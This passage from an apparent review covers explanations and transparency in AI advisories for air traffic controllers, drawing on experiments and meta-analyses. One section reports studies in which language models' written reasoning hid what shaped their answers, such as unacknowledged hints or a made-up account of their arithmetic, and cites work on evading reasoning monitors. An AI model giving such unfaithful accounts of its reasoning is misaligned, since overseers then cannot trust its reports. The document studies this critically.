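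At A's present speed, the wedge covers headings from about 080 to 100 degrees, so the advised heading of 105 is outside it and 095 is inside. A heading of 075 would also be safe and take A in front of B. Slowing from 480 to about 400 knots on the present heading would work too, but an airliner at cruising height may be unable to fly that slowly, in which case that speed falls inside the inner edge of the ring.

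Each of the other aircraft adds its own wedge, and nearby aircraft produce wide ones. Borst and colleagues point out that the diagram can also show why a rule of thumb works. Controllers often turn the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one, and the diagram shows more free space on that side.

Zou and colleagues describe two related displays. One marks conflict zones along an aircraft's track, and the other marks where a controller could safely place a single extra waypoint. LORD, a tool at Maastricht that came out of research at the Dutch university TU Delft, uses the same principle as the solution space diagram. According to TU Delft (2024), the Maastricht centre's earlier software identified potential conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions.

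The diagram's accuracy depends on its data. If B were really 5 nautical miles south of its reported position, heading 105 would bring A within 4.3 nautical miles of B, but the diagram would still mark that heading as free.

### One advisory on three displays

Westin and colleagues compared three ways to present an advisory. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The next added the solution space diagram, and the most detailed also added a written explanation that included the closest distance the system was aiming for.

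For the 15-degree turn, the bare line would run from A towards heading 105. The controller would know what to do but would have to work out which conflict the turn solves and how much room it leaves. Experienced controllers can often see this from the radar picture, at least when traffic is light.

The diagram would show the controller that the new heading is just outside B's wedge, that a 5-degree turn would not be enough, and that a left turn is available. It would also show whether a third aircraft blocks either side, but not why the system chose right over left, or 15 degrees over 20.

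A sentence might read, "Turn A right to heading 105 to pass 7.4 miles behind B." This states the aim of the advisory, so a controller who prefers a margin of 6 or 10 miles can disagree with that specific figure. It doesn't explain why the system aims for 7.4 miles. None of the three displays shows how the network arrived at its answer.

### Explaining the model or showing the task

The solution space diagram comes from ecological interface design, an approach that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial process control in the early 1990s. The designer works out what limits the operator's actions, such as physical laws and separation rules, and makes those limits visible. Borst and colleagues contrast this approach with showing a single optimised solution, which may fail when its assumptions don't hold.

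A display of this kind would look the same whether the advisory came from a neural network, a search tree or a colleague. It shows whether the advice is acceptable and what else would work, which is mostly what a controller needs when there are 30 seconds to accept or refuse a turn. An engineer looking for a fault in the network needs an explanation of the model, which shows why the system gave that advice.

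One European project used both approaches. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes one tool for planners who balance traffic against capacity a day ahead and another for controllers who resolve conflicts minutes ahead. For the planners, the team trained a decision tree to imitate the neural network that assigned delays. For each decision, the tree showed the main factors and those that would have favoured an alternative.

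The controllers' tool had no component for explaining its model. It listed the aircraft in conflict, when they would lose separation, their closest point of approach and the severity of the conflict, and it ranked possible instructions. Planners who tried the first tool thought that details of how the algorithm reached its solution would probably be more useful in training and certification than in daily work.

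Hurter and colleagues' heat map falls between the two approaches. Their program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. It scores each candidate by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the routes and the number of instructions the controller must give. The heat map colours the routes the algorithm tried, with green for safe areas and red for conflicts, so the controller sees both the limits of the task and what the algorithm explored.

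A possible weakness of the map is that a green route may be safe only if the other aircraft also turn, because each candidate contains a route for every aircraft. A controller who picks one green route for each aircraft could combine routes that the algorithm never tried together.

A display that shows only the task cannot misrepresent the model, because it does not describe the model. For the same reason, it may hide a recurring fault in the model's decisions. If a network always turned eastbound aircraft right, each turn could look acceptable on the diagram, and the controller might not notice the pattern for weeks.

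### Plausible explanations that are wrong about the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, especially when it comes from a separate program.

Suppose a decision tree like the one in Valle and colleagues' planning tool is trained to imitate the network that always turns eastbound aircraft right, but learns to pass behind the crossing aircraft. In the crossing example, both turn A right, and the tree's explanation sounds like good practice. But if B came from the north, A would have to turn left to pass behind it. The network would still turn A right, sending it in front of B, and a controller who had believed the explanation would be surprised.

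Testing how often the tree and the network agree would reveal this only if the test included enough traffic from the north. A high overall agreement rate could hide a complete failure in one kind of crossing.

A similar doubt applies to Mehmeti and colleagues' bar charts. The researchers interpret the tall bars for the no-fly zone as evidence that the network attends to safety when the aircraft is close to the zone. In the set-up they describe, the zone never moves, so two of the six inputs stay constant during training. The network can therefore learn to avoid the zone from the aircraft's own position. The bars show that the network's score would change if those inputs changed, but not that it has learned to track the zone. A better test would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft goes round the new position.

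The bars also measure changes in the highest score, but the aircraft's choice depends on the differences between the three scores. An input that raised all three equally would have a tall bar but would not affect the turn.

Some attribution methods fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. Some methods still produced much the same picture. Plain gradients, the method Mehmeti and colleagues used, passed this test, but that does not settle the other two doubts.

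### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations added to a black box model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. An added explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model instead.

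Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. On data with meaningful features, several kinds of model often perform about equally well, and Rudin expects that a careful search will usually find an interpretable one among them. In one of the paper's examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used. Rudin accepts that building interpretable models can take more effort and expertise.

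One reply is that the argument works best against explanations meant to approximate a whole model. A counterfactual can describe only part of a model's behaviour and still be exactly right. If engineers rerun the network with B 7.1 nautical miles further south and it no longer advises a turn, the counterfactual is true of the network. The danger is that the controller will infer a general rule from this one case.

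Another reply is that reliability matters more than understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors use effective drugs without knowing how they work, and argues for careful testing of accuracy instead of requiring explanations. Valle and colleagues similarly report that air traffic planners trust an existing algorithm that allocates delays, though it is a black box to them, because it solves their problem. But a bad allocation of delays wastes time, and planners see the results every day. A conflict-resolution system might fail dangerously once in several years, so its everyday record would be weaker evidence of its reliability.

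There may also be no interpretable model that performs well enough. This is most plausible for images and language, where individual pixels or words mean little on their own. Conflict resolution is a better candidate for Rudin's approach because its main inputs are positions, speeds and headings, and the geometry is well understood. Zou and colleagues' planner shows that an interpretable method can be fast enough, although they tested it only with constant speeds, known routes and no changes of height. A sector with climbing aircraft, storms and uncertain pilot responses is harder to plan for.

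Designers can also separate choosing a turn from checking it. A neural network could propose the 15-degree turn, and a short program could confirm the 7.4 miles with the formulas for t and d. The check would catch a turn that led straight into another conflict, but it would not explain why the network chose that turn.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any advisory. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments in 2025 showed that this text can leave out what determined the answer, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached that answer.

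In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning supported the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint's influence.

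In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic team (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model's answer was correct, and the school method would also have produced it, but the model had not used that method.

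Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and its use of the hints became visible in the text. Likewise, a model that must calculate t and d in writing to find a safe turn would leave steps that someone could check. If the model can instead produce "15 degrees right" directly, its paragraph about passing behind B may have played no part in the choice.

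A fixed sentence such as "pass 7.4 miles behind B" avoids this problem if a program fills in the number from the advisory's own calculation. A language model's free text needs two checks. Engineers can use the formulas to check the distance. To find out whether passing behind B was the reason, they would have to change the traffic, for example by bringing B from the north, and see whether the model then turned A left.

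## What explanations do to trust, speed and accuracy on average

A faithful explanation is useful in practice only if it changes what operators think or do. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether explanations do this, most of them outside control rooms. Some researchers have combined the results in meta-analyses to estimate the average effect.

### Explainability and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust across 90 studies published from 2017 to 2024. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The abstract describes the result as moderate, but correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak on the paper's own scale. Squaring 0.196 gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

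Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in most settings is between about zero and just under 0.4, so the average is a poor estimate for any one system.

The studies used different kinds of explanation. Thirty used methods that work on any model, such as the feature-attribution methods SHAP and LIME. Another 25 used interpretable models, and 20 used visual methods such as heat maps. Users saw the explanations as interactive dashboards, written accounts or charts. Sixty studies measured trust with questionnaires. The other 30 used interviews, observation and similar methods, which do not readily yield a correlation.

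Explanations may lead people to trust an AI, but trust may also lead people to use its explanations, and a correlation between the two doesn't show which came first. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26), while people who trusted it less used the underlying evidence more. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

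Explanations sometimes hardly affect trust. Atf and Lewis describe a Vienna project in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had built it. In Lee and See's terms, their trust rested on the tool's purpose, and information about its process added little.

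### Explanations and accuracy

A larger question for safety is whether explanations help people make better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. It compared people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no help and to people who had AI advice without explanations.

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
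|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people without help. An effect of 0.09 means the same person does better than about 54% of people given the advice without an explanation, where 50% would mean no difference.

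Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Suppose people classify 60% of cases correctly on their own and 75% when they see an AI's answers. If accuracy stays at 75% when explanations are added, the explanations haven't improved it, but a comparison with people working alone would still show a gain of 15 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully report that operators performed better with its explainable system even if the explanations made no difference.

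Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. Common problems were not describing how participants were assigned to groups and removing participants after assignment. In the comparison with unexplained advice, the average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduces the overall average to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

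Haag's results suggest that the small average hides few settings where explanations cause harm or bring large benefits. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the disagreement between studies disappeared and the average changed only slightly, to 0.10.

The type of explanation made no clear difference either. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar past examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. The three types may still differ, because the plausible range for counterfactuals alone runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. People have to reason about a hypothetical case to use a counterfactual, which may help someone learning the task but not someone who has to classify a case quickly.

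How an explanation is presented may matter as much as its type. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with counterfactuals that give a range. In the crossing example, a single value might be "no turn needed if B were 7.1 miles further south", and a range might be "no turn needed if B were at least 7.1 miles further south". Only people who saw ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key information about the case, because then every group relied on the AI most of the time.

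### Transparency in control tasks

Haag's analysis covers only decisions that are either right or wrong, and measures only their accuracy. Researchers who study control tasks more often vary the transparency of a display, and also measure workload and situation awareness. In the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the results depended on the operator's role.

In six experiments, participants judged proposals from the system, as a controller judges an advisory. Three found that greater transparency helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and one found no effect. Workload did not rise in any of them. Responses were faster in two experiments, slower in one and unchanged in another. In one study, airline pilots assessing suggested diversion airports checked the suggestions less when the display was more transparent. Checking less saves time if the suggestions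 are good, but it can also lead to automation bias.

In five experiments, participants supervised a system and stepped in when necessary. Transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance and reduce their workload, but a series of experiments with licensed nuclear operators had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes this series, which took place in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. When the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster and found the work less complex. In a later experiment, an automatic agent ran the whole plant, and operators who had extra screens showing its activities noticed fewer deviations from normal operation. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that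 the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

The effects were unclear in the remaining six experiments. Participants in these experiments only monitored the system, so few of the studies measured performance.

Every experiment in the review compared less information with more. Displays that added the system's reasoning also showed its goals, and displays that added predictions usually showed both the goals and the reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell from the results which piece of information helped. A controller might do as well with just the proposed turn and the predicted closest distance, without the reasoning.

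Differences in reporting prevented van de Merwe and colleagues from calculating an average effect, and researchers who have tried disagree. *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues did find benefits to accuracy and speed. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises that meta-analysis inconsistently, describing the effect on accuracy as large in one passage and small to medium in another.

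### An experiment with uncrewed vehicles

Van de Merwe and colleagues did not require trust as an outcome, but an Australian experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) measured it alongside speed, accuracy and workload. The experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied both the system's reliability and its transparency. Its 193 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 20.6.

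Each participant completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each. In every mission they chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing how long each would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors varied by mission. Thunderstorms and other conditions along a vehicle's route could raise or lower its scores. An automated aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B.

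With medium transparency, the display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle and which vehicle it rated better on each quality. High transparency added the conditions the aid had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The aid sometimes left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. It was 65% reliable for half of the participants and 90% reliable for the rest. The researchers did not tell participants these figures, but described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as "highly reliable".

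Participants also had to state whether the aid's information was accurate, because the aid could recommend the right vehicle despite an error in its calculation. A response counted as a hit if the participant chose Plan A when it was right and judged the information correctly, and as a correct rejection if they chose Plan B when Plan A was wrong. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the aid had been right.

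| Measure | Medium → high transparency | 65% → 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% → 94% | 88% → 93% |
| Correct rejections | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 → 13.5 seconds | 17.2 → 14.3 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 → 53.0 | No significant difference |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant difference | 2.30 → 3.14 |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 60.3 → 64.8 | 56.3 → 68.7 |

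In one experiment, higher transparency cut the time people took to reach a correct decision by a quarter and made the work feel easier, but it did not change their trust. Reliability affected trust much more than it affected anything else the experiment measured.

The aid's transparency and reliability also interacted. With medium transparency, people had fewer hits when they used the less reliable aid, but with high transparency, the aid's reliability no longer affected the hit rate. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented disuse, because people could judge each recommendation on its merits without having to rely on the aid's general record.

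Part of the improvement may have come from spotting errors in the aid's arithmetic, which the high-transparency display showed, rather than from accepting more good plans. Participants who chose the right vehicle but missed such an error did not score a hit. Both skills would be useful to a controller, but only accepting more good plans would reduce disuse.

Transparency did not help people catch bad plans. People using the 90% reliable aid rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations at either level of transparency.

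### Why trust and performance can move separately

The high-transparency display in this experiment saved people work by showing the aid's adjustments for relevant conditions on the chart. With medium transparency, people had to find those conditions on a map and check whether the aid's totals allowed for them. Similarly, if an air traffic control display states that two aircraft will pass 7.4 nautical miles apart, the controller doesn't have to estimate the distance and can decide faster without trusting the system more.

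Participants may have based their trust on the aid's results. By the end of the session, they had seen 120 of them and knew roughly how often the aid was wrong, so an explanation could add little. Gegoff and colleagues did not find that trust rose more with the reliable aid. This is evidence against another possibility, that the clearer display increased trust by making the aid easier to follow but reduced it by exposing errors, so that the two effects cancelled out. The reliable aid had fewer errors to expose, so trust in it should have risen more.

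A trust score is also an average over many decisions, whereas performance depends on getting each one right. Suppose a system gives 100 advisories, of which 80 are good:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted | 66 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Bad advisories accepted | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 92 |

The operator accepts 80 advisories with or without explanations and may well give the system the same trust rating in both cases, but makes 20 more correct decisions with explanations.

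The same gap between trust and use appears when researchers vary a system's reliability instead of its transparency. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that higher reliability increased people's trust ratings twice as fast as it increased their use of the automation. Designers who improve a system may therefore overestimate how much more operators will use it if they judge by trust ratings.

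Explanations can sometimes raise trust. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students did the same kind of vehicle task with an aid that was 75% reliable. Their trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5 with higher transparency. This time the less transparent display showed almost none of the aid's reasoning, and each student used both displays, which makes a difference easier to detect. The increase was still less than a quarter of the one Gegoff and colleagues found when the aid was more reliable.

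Tatasciore and colleagues also separated the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to agree. They used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of good plans a person accepts, and F is the proportion of bad plans they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a more negative c means they tend more strongly to agree with the aid.

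Transparency made people better at telling good plans from bad (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but also more inclined to accept plans in general (c moved from −0.25 to −0.39). They accepted 91% of good plans, up from 86%, while their rejection of bad plans stayed almost the same, at 72% and 73%. Without the greater inclination to accept, their better discrimination would have helped them reject more bad plans too.

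The aid could also display its confidence level, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall effect on trust or accuracy, but people accepted more of the aid's plans, both good and bad, when the displayed confidence was high. In a simulated ship-steering task, Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from displaying an aid's confidence.

### From students to licensed operators

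Of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 used participants who were not experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used people experienced in the task, and in two of those they were ordinary car drivers. How much this matters depends on which result is being applied to a control room.

The gain in speed is the least likely to carry over unchanged to experienced controllers. The students had learned the task that morning and benefited from a display that did some of the arithmetic for them. An experienced controller may see at a glance that a turn will pass behind the other aircraft, so reading the explanation would take extra time. But saving 4.5 seconds would matter more to a controller with a dozen other aircraft to watch than to a student whose only task was the one mission on the screen.

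Experts also differ from students in how much they need the advice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time during training, without the aid. The aid was right only 75% of the time. Participants' rates of acceptance and rejection imply that their accuracy with the aid was about 82.5% with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. So the low-transparency aid may have added nothing to what they could do alone, and even this comparison favors the aid, because they had more practice by the time they used it. A controller who is much better than the system at choosing turns could lose accuracy by following it. For that controller, the main value of an explanation would be to show quickly when to ignore the advice.

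The finding that trust depends mostly on reliability probably applies to experts too, because they also judge a tool by its record. But the students were told after every decision whether they were right, in a session of two to two and a half hours. A controller who rejects an advisory rarely finds out whether it would have worked, so explanations might matter more where feedback is scarce. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield interviewed had also learned over years where their tools went wrong. If explanations speed up that kind of learning, a single session would not show most of the benefit. It would also not show the harm if operators stopped reading the explanations after a month.

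The aids in these experiments also failed far more often than a certified system should. At 90% reliability, a student met about 12 failures in 120 missions. If an advisory system were wrong once in 10,000 cases, a student would have about a 1% chance of seeing any error in 120 missions. The experiments therefore test how people use a system they know to be fallible, so the results may apply to an early prototype but not to a mature tool that operators have stopped questioning.

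Classification tasks are also limited because they have one right answer. In the first crossing example, a controller who rejected the advised left turn and turned the aircraft 10 degrees right would also have solved the problem, but scoring based on agreement with correct advice would count that as an error. Choosing a heading is closer to ranking options or choosing a value on a continuous scale, and Haag excluded those tasks.

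These limits weaken any claim that explanations will make operators trust a system or perform better, but they don't justify the opposite claim. The near-zero average for accuracy comes mostly from studies of people making isolated judgements, while some experiments on control tasks show useful gains from displays that match the work. Only experiments with licensed controllers can settle whether those gains hold for operators with firm views about how to separate aircraft.

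## Experiments with air traffic controllers

An experienced controller who sees a conflict usually has a solution in mind already and weighs any advisory against it. European researchers have tested two ways to make controllers more willing to accept advisories. One is to add explanations to the display. The other is to increase conformance, which is how closely an advisory matches what the controller would have chosen.

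### Advice copied from the controller

Researchers on the MUFASA project asked whether controllers would take advice from a system that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such system existed, so the researchers faked one. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, which involved 16 controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland. The title is the project's term for a match between how a system seems to solve problems and how the operator solves them.

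The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Two weeks later, they used what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflicts. The rest replayed a colleague's solution, which was safe but different, such as a turn for the other aircraft. To disguise the traffic, the researchers rotated the map and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

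Each advisory appeared as a line on a solution space diagram, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

Heavy traffic raised acceptance by about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully assess the advice when they were short of time. The simulator ran at four times normal speed, which would have added to the time pressure. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the advice suits the controller or that the controller has too little time to assess it fully.

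The researchers also varied the level of automation. Some advisories needed the controller's approval (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), while the system carried out others after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed them (level 6). The researchers detected no difference between the two levels, but controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so the levels seldom differed in practice.

Most surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They had no reason to think these were unsafe, because the researchers had told them that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The researchers had also encouraged them to look for a solution they preferred.

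### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

One possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) tested this with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same right-angle crossing four times, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition.

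The controllers' consistency depended on how the researchers described the solution. Eleven of the 14 were consistent in where they sent the aircraft they turned first. Seven sent it behind the other aircraft and four in front. But only three consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right.

In the crossing example, turning A right takes it behind B, and turning B left takes it behind A. A controller who always steers one aircraft behind the other might choose either turn, and might reject a replay of one turn on a day when the other seemed more natural. This could explain some of the rejections at Shannon, but the follow-up used different people, so it could not test this explanation.

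Controllers might also have been biased against automation. To test this, the researchers showed five experienced controllers 20 advisories and told them that some came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20, so there were too few rejections to reveal a bias. They rated the "human" solutions slightly safer and noticeably more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

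Two participants said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One wrote, "Had no reason to distrust them." Acceptance is therefore an unreliable measure of agreement, as it is of trust.

Westin thinks conformance is most useful when a new system is being introduced. Controllers may not use a system until they trust it, but they need experience with it to develop that trust. Advice that resembles their own solutions could encourage them to start using it, and the follow-up suggests that the system could then move gradually towards better solutions. However, Westin warns that conformance can raise trust whether or not the system is reliable, and a system that imitates a controller will also copy the controller's mistakes.

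### Clearer displays without more agreement

The nine trainees in the Swedish follow-up also compared two versions of the solution space diagram. One showed the headings blocked at the aircraft's current speed only, and the other showed those blocked at every speed the aircraft could fly. The trainees said that the full diagram was more cluttered but made it much easier to understand the reasoning behind an advisory. They accepted 26 of 36 advisories, and the version of the diagram did not affect how many they accepted.

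Nine trainees are too few to show that a clearer display never affects acceptance. A later project, MAHALO, tested the question with a larger and more experienced group. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32, after finding errors in the data of the other two. The 18 Italian participants averaged 21 years' experience and the 14 Swedish participants averaged 16.5, compared with 2.5 for the Shannon controllers.

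Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand and returned four or six weeks later to supervise an automated agent. The agent handled routine traffic and proposed a heading change for each conflict. The researchers varied the conformance of its proposals:

- Personal advisories imitated the individual controller's solutions.
- Group advisories came from a neural network trained on solutions from many controllers.
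- Optimised advisories came from a program that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The display showed the line alone, the line with a solution space diagram, or both with a sentence stating the target distance. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, one with aircraft converging at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading, or replace the advice with another instruction. They also rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

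| Scenario | Distance the optimised advisory aimed for | Advisories with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Conformance affected agreement in three of the four cases, but controllers did not favour the same type of advisory throughout. Their changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, controllers altered the closest distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advisory was optimised and 1.62 when it was personal, whereas in the Swedish one the averages were 2.02 and 0.70 respectively.

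Part of the explanation is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries, because the researchers had given the program different options. In Italy it proposed a small, early turn that let the aircraft pass fairly close together. In Sweden it waited longer and aimed for about twice the legal minimum separation. The Italian controllers may simply have liked efficient advice that came early.

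Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Controllers tended to respond less favourably to the more transparent displays, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Because they analysed the two countries separately, with 18 and 14 people, they could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Comparing the advice with one's own preference

Westin and colleagues think the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to see that the advised separation differed from the one they preferred. In the crossing example, the advised 15-degree turn takes A past B at 7.4 nautical miles. A controller who likes a gap of about 10 miles might accept the advisory without working out the distance if it is shown only as a line. If a sentence on the display states the distance, the same controller may understand the advisory better but agree with it less, and increase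 the turn to 20 degrees, which gives 9.8 miles.

Opposite reactions of this kind can cancel out in an average. Suppose eight controllers like the advised distance and eight want a wider one. When the display shows only a line, six from each group accept the advice. When it also shows the distance, all eight who like that distance accept, but only four of the others do. Acceptance is 12 out of 16 either way, although showing the distance changed four decisions.

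To explore this account, the researchers split the controllers into a "closer" and a "farther" group, based on how close their usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target separation. Each group had nine controllers in Italy and seven in Sweden. If the account is right, the two groups should differ most when the display states the distance.

Some results fit this explanation well. With the fullest display, in the Italian 134-degree scenario, the median change to the advised distance was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the farther group. In the Swedish 134-degree scenario, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, the farther group agreed with the advice more than the closer group did when they saw only the line. With the fullest display, the closer group agreed more, but that difference was not statistically significant.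 The farther group may not have noticed the mismatch until the display showed it.

Other results fit this account less well. The researchers report 11 significant differences between the groups. Six occurred with the fullest display, all in the direction the account predicts. But four occurred with the bare line, and in three of those the closer group also responded more favourably. Preferences therefore mattered even when the display did not include the distance, perhaps because experienced controllers can estimate it from the radar picture. In the Swedish 134-degree scenario, the farther group also did not follow the general tendency to respond worse as the display became fuller.

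The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Seven measures, two countries, two scenarios and three displays make 84 possible comparisons, and chance alone would make about four of them significant at the usual 5% threshold. Eleven were significant, which is more than chance alone would predict, but any one of them could still be due to chance.

The cutoff between the "closer" and "farther" groups also varied by scenario. In the Italian 134-degree scenario, controllers were in the farther group if their usual separation differed from the system's target by more than 1.1 nautical miles. In the Swedish one, the cutoff was 2.9 nautical miles. A difference of 2 nautical miles would therefore have put a controller in the farther group in Italy but the closer group in Sweden.

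In the Italian 134-degree scenario, agreement with group advisories rose as the display became fuller, but agreement with personal advisories fell. The fall is harder to explain, because personal advisories should have matched controllers' preferences, and a display that revealed the match should have increased agreement.

The personal advisories may not have closely matched each controller's own solutions, however. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable network for each controller, so they built the advisories from patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. But most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. In the Italian 68-degree scenario, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal ones were. MAHALO was therefore a weaker test of conformance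 than MUFASA, which used replays of the controllers' own solutions.

With only two scenarios, it is also hard to know which results would apply to other traffic. A stronger test would use some advisories that match each controller's preferred distance and others that differ from it by a fixed amount. If the account is right, stating the distance should increase acceptance of the matching advisories and reduce acceptance of the others.

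*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws design guidelines from the project and concludes that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. The results do not fully support this conclusion, since the personal advisories did worse than the optimised ones in one of the Italian scenarios. It also treats "the right thing" as what the controller would have done, which may be wrong.

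Their advice to focus explanations on disagreements is easier to defend. They recommend that when the system goes against a controller's preference, it should explain why its solution is better. None of MAHALO's displays did this. A controller who read that the system was aiming for 7.4 miles could see that it disagreed with them, but not why 7.4 was better than 10. A reason such as "a wider turn would conflict with a third aircraft" might have changed the controller's mind.

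### Explanations under time pressure

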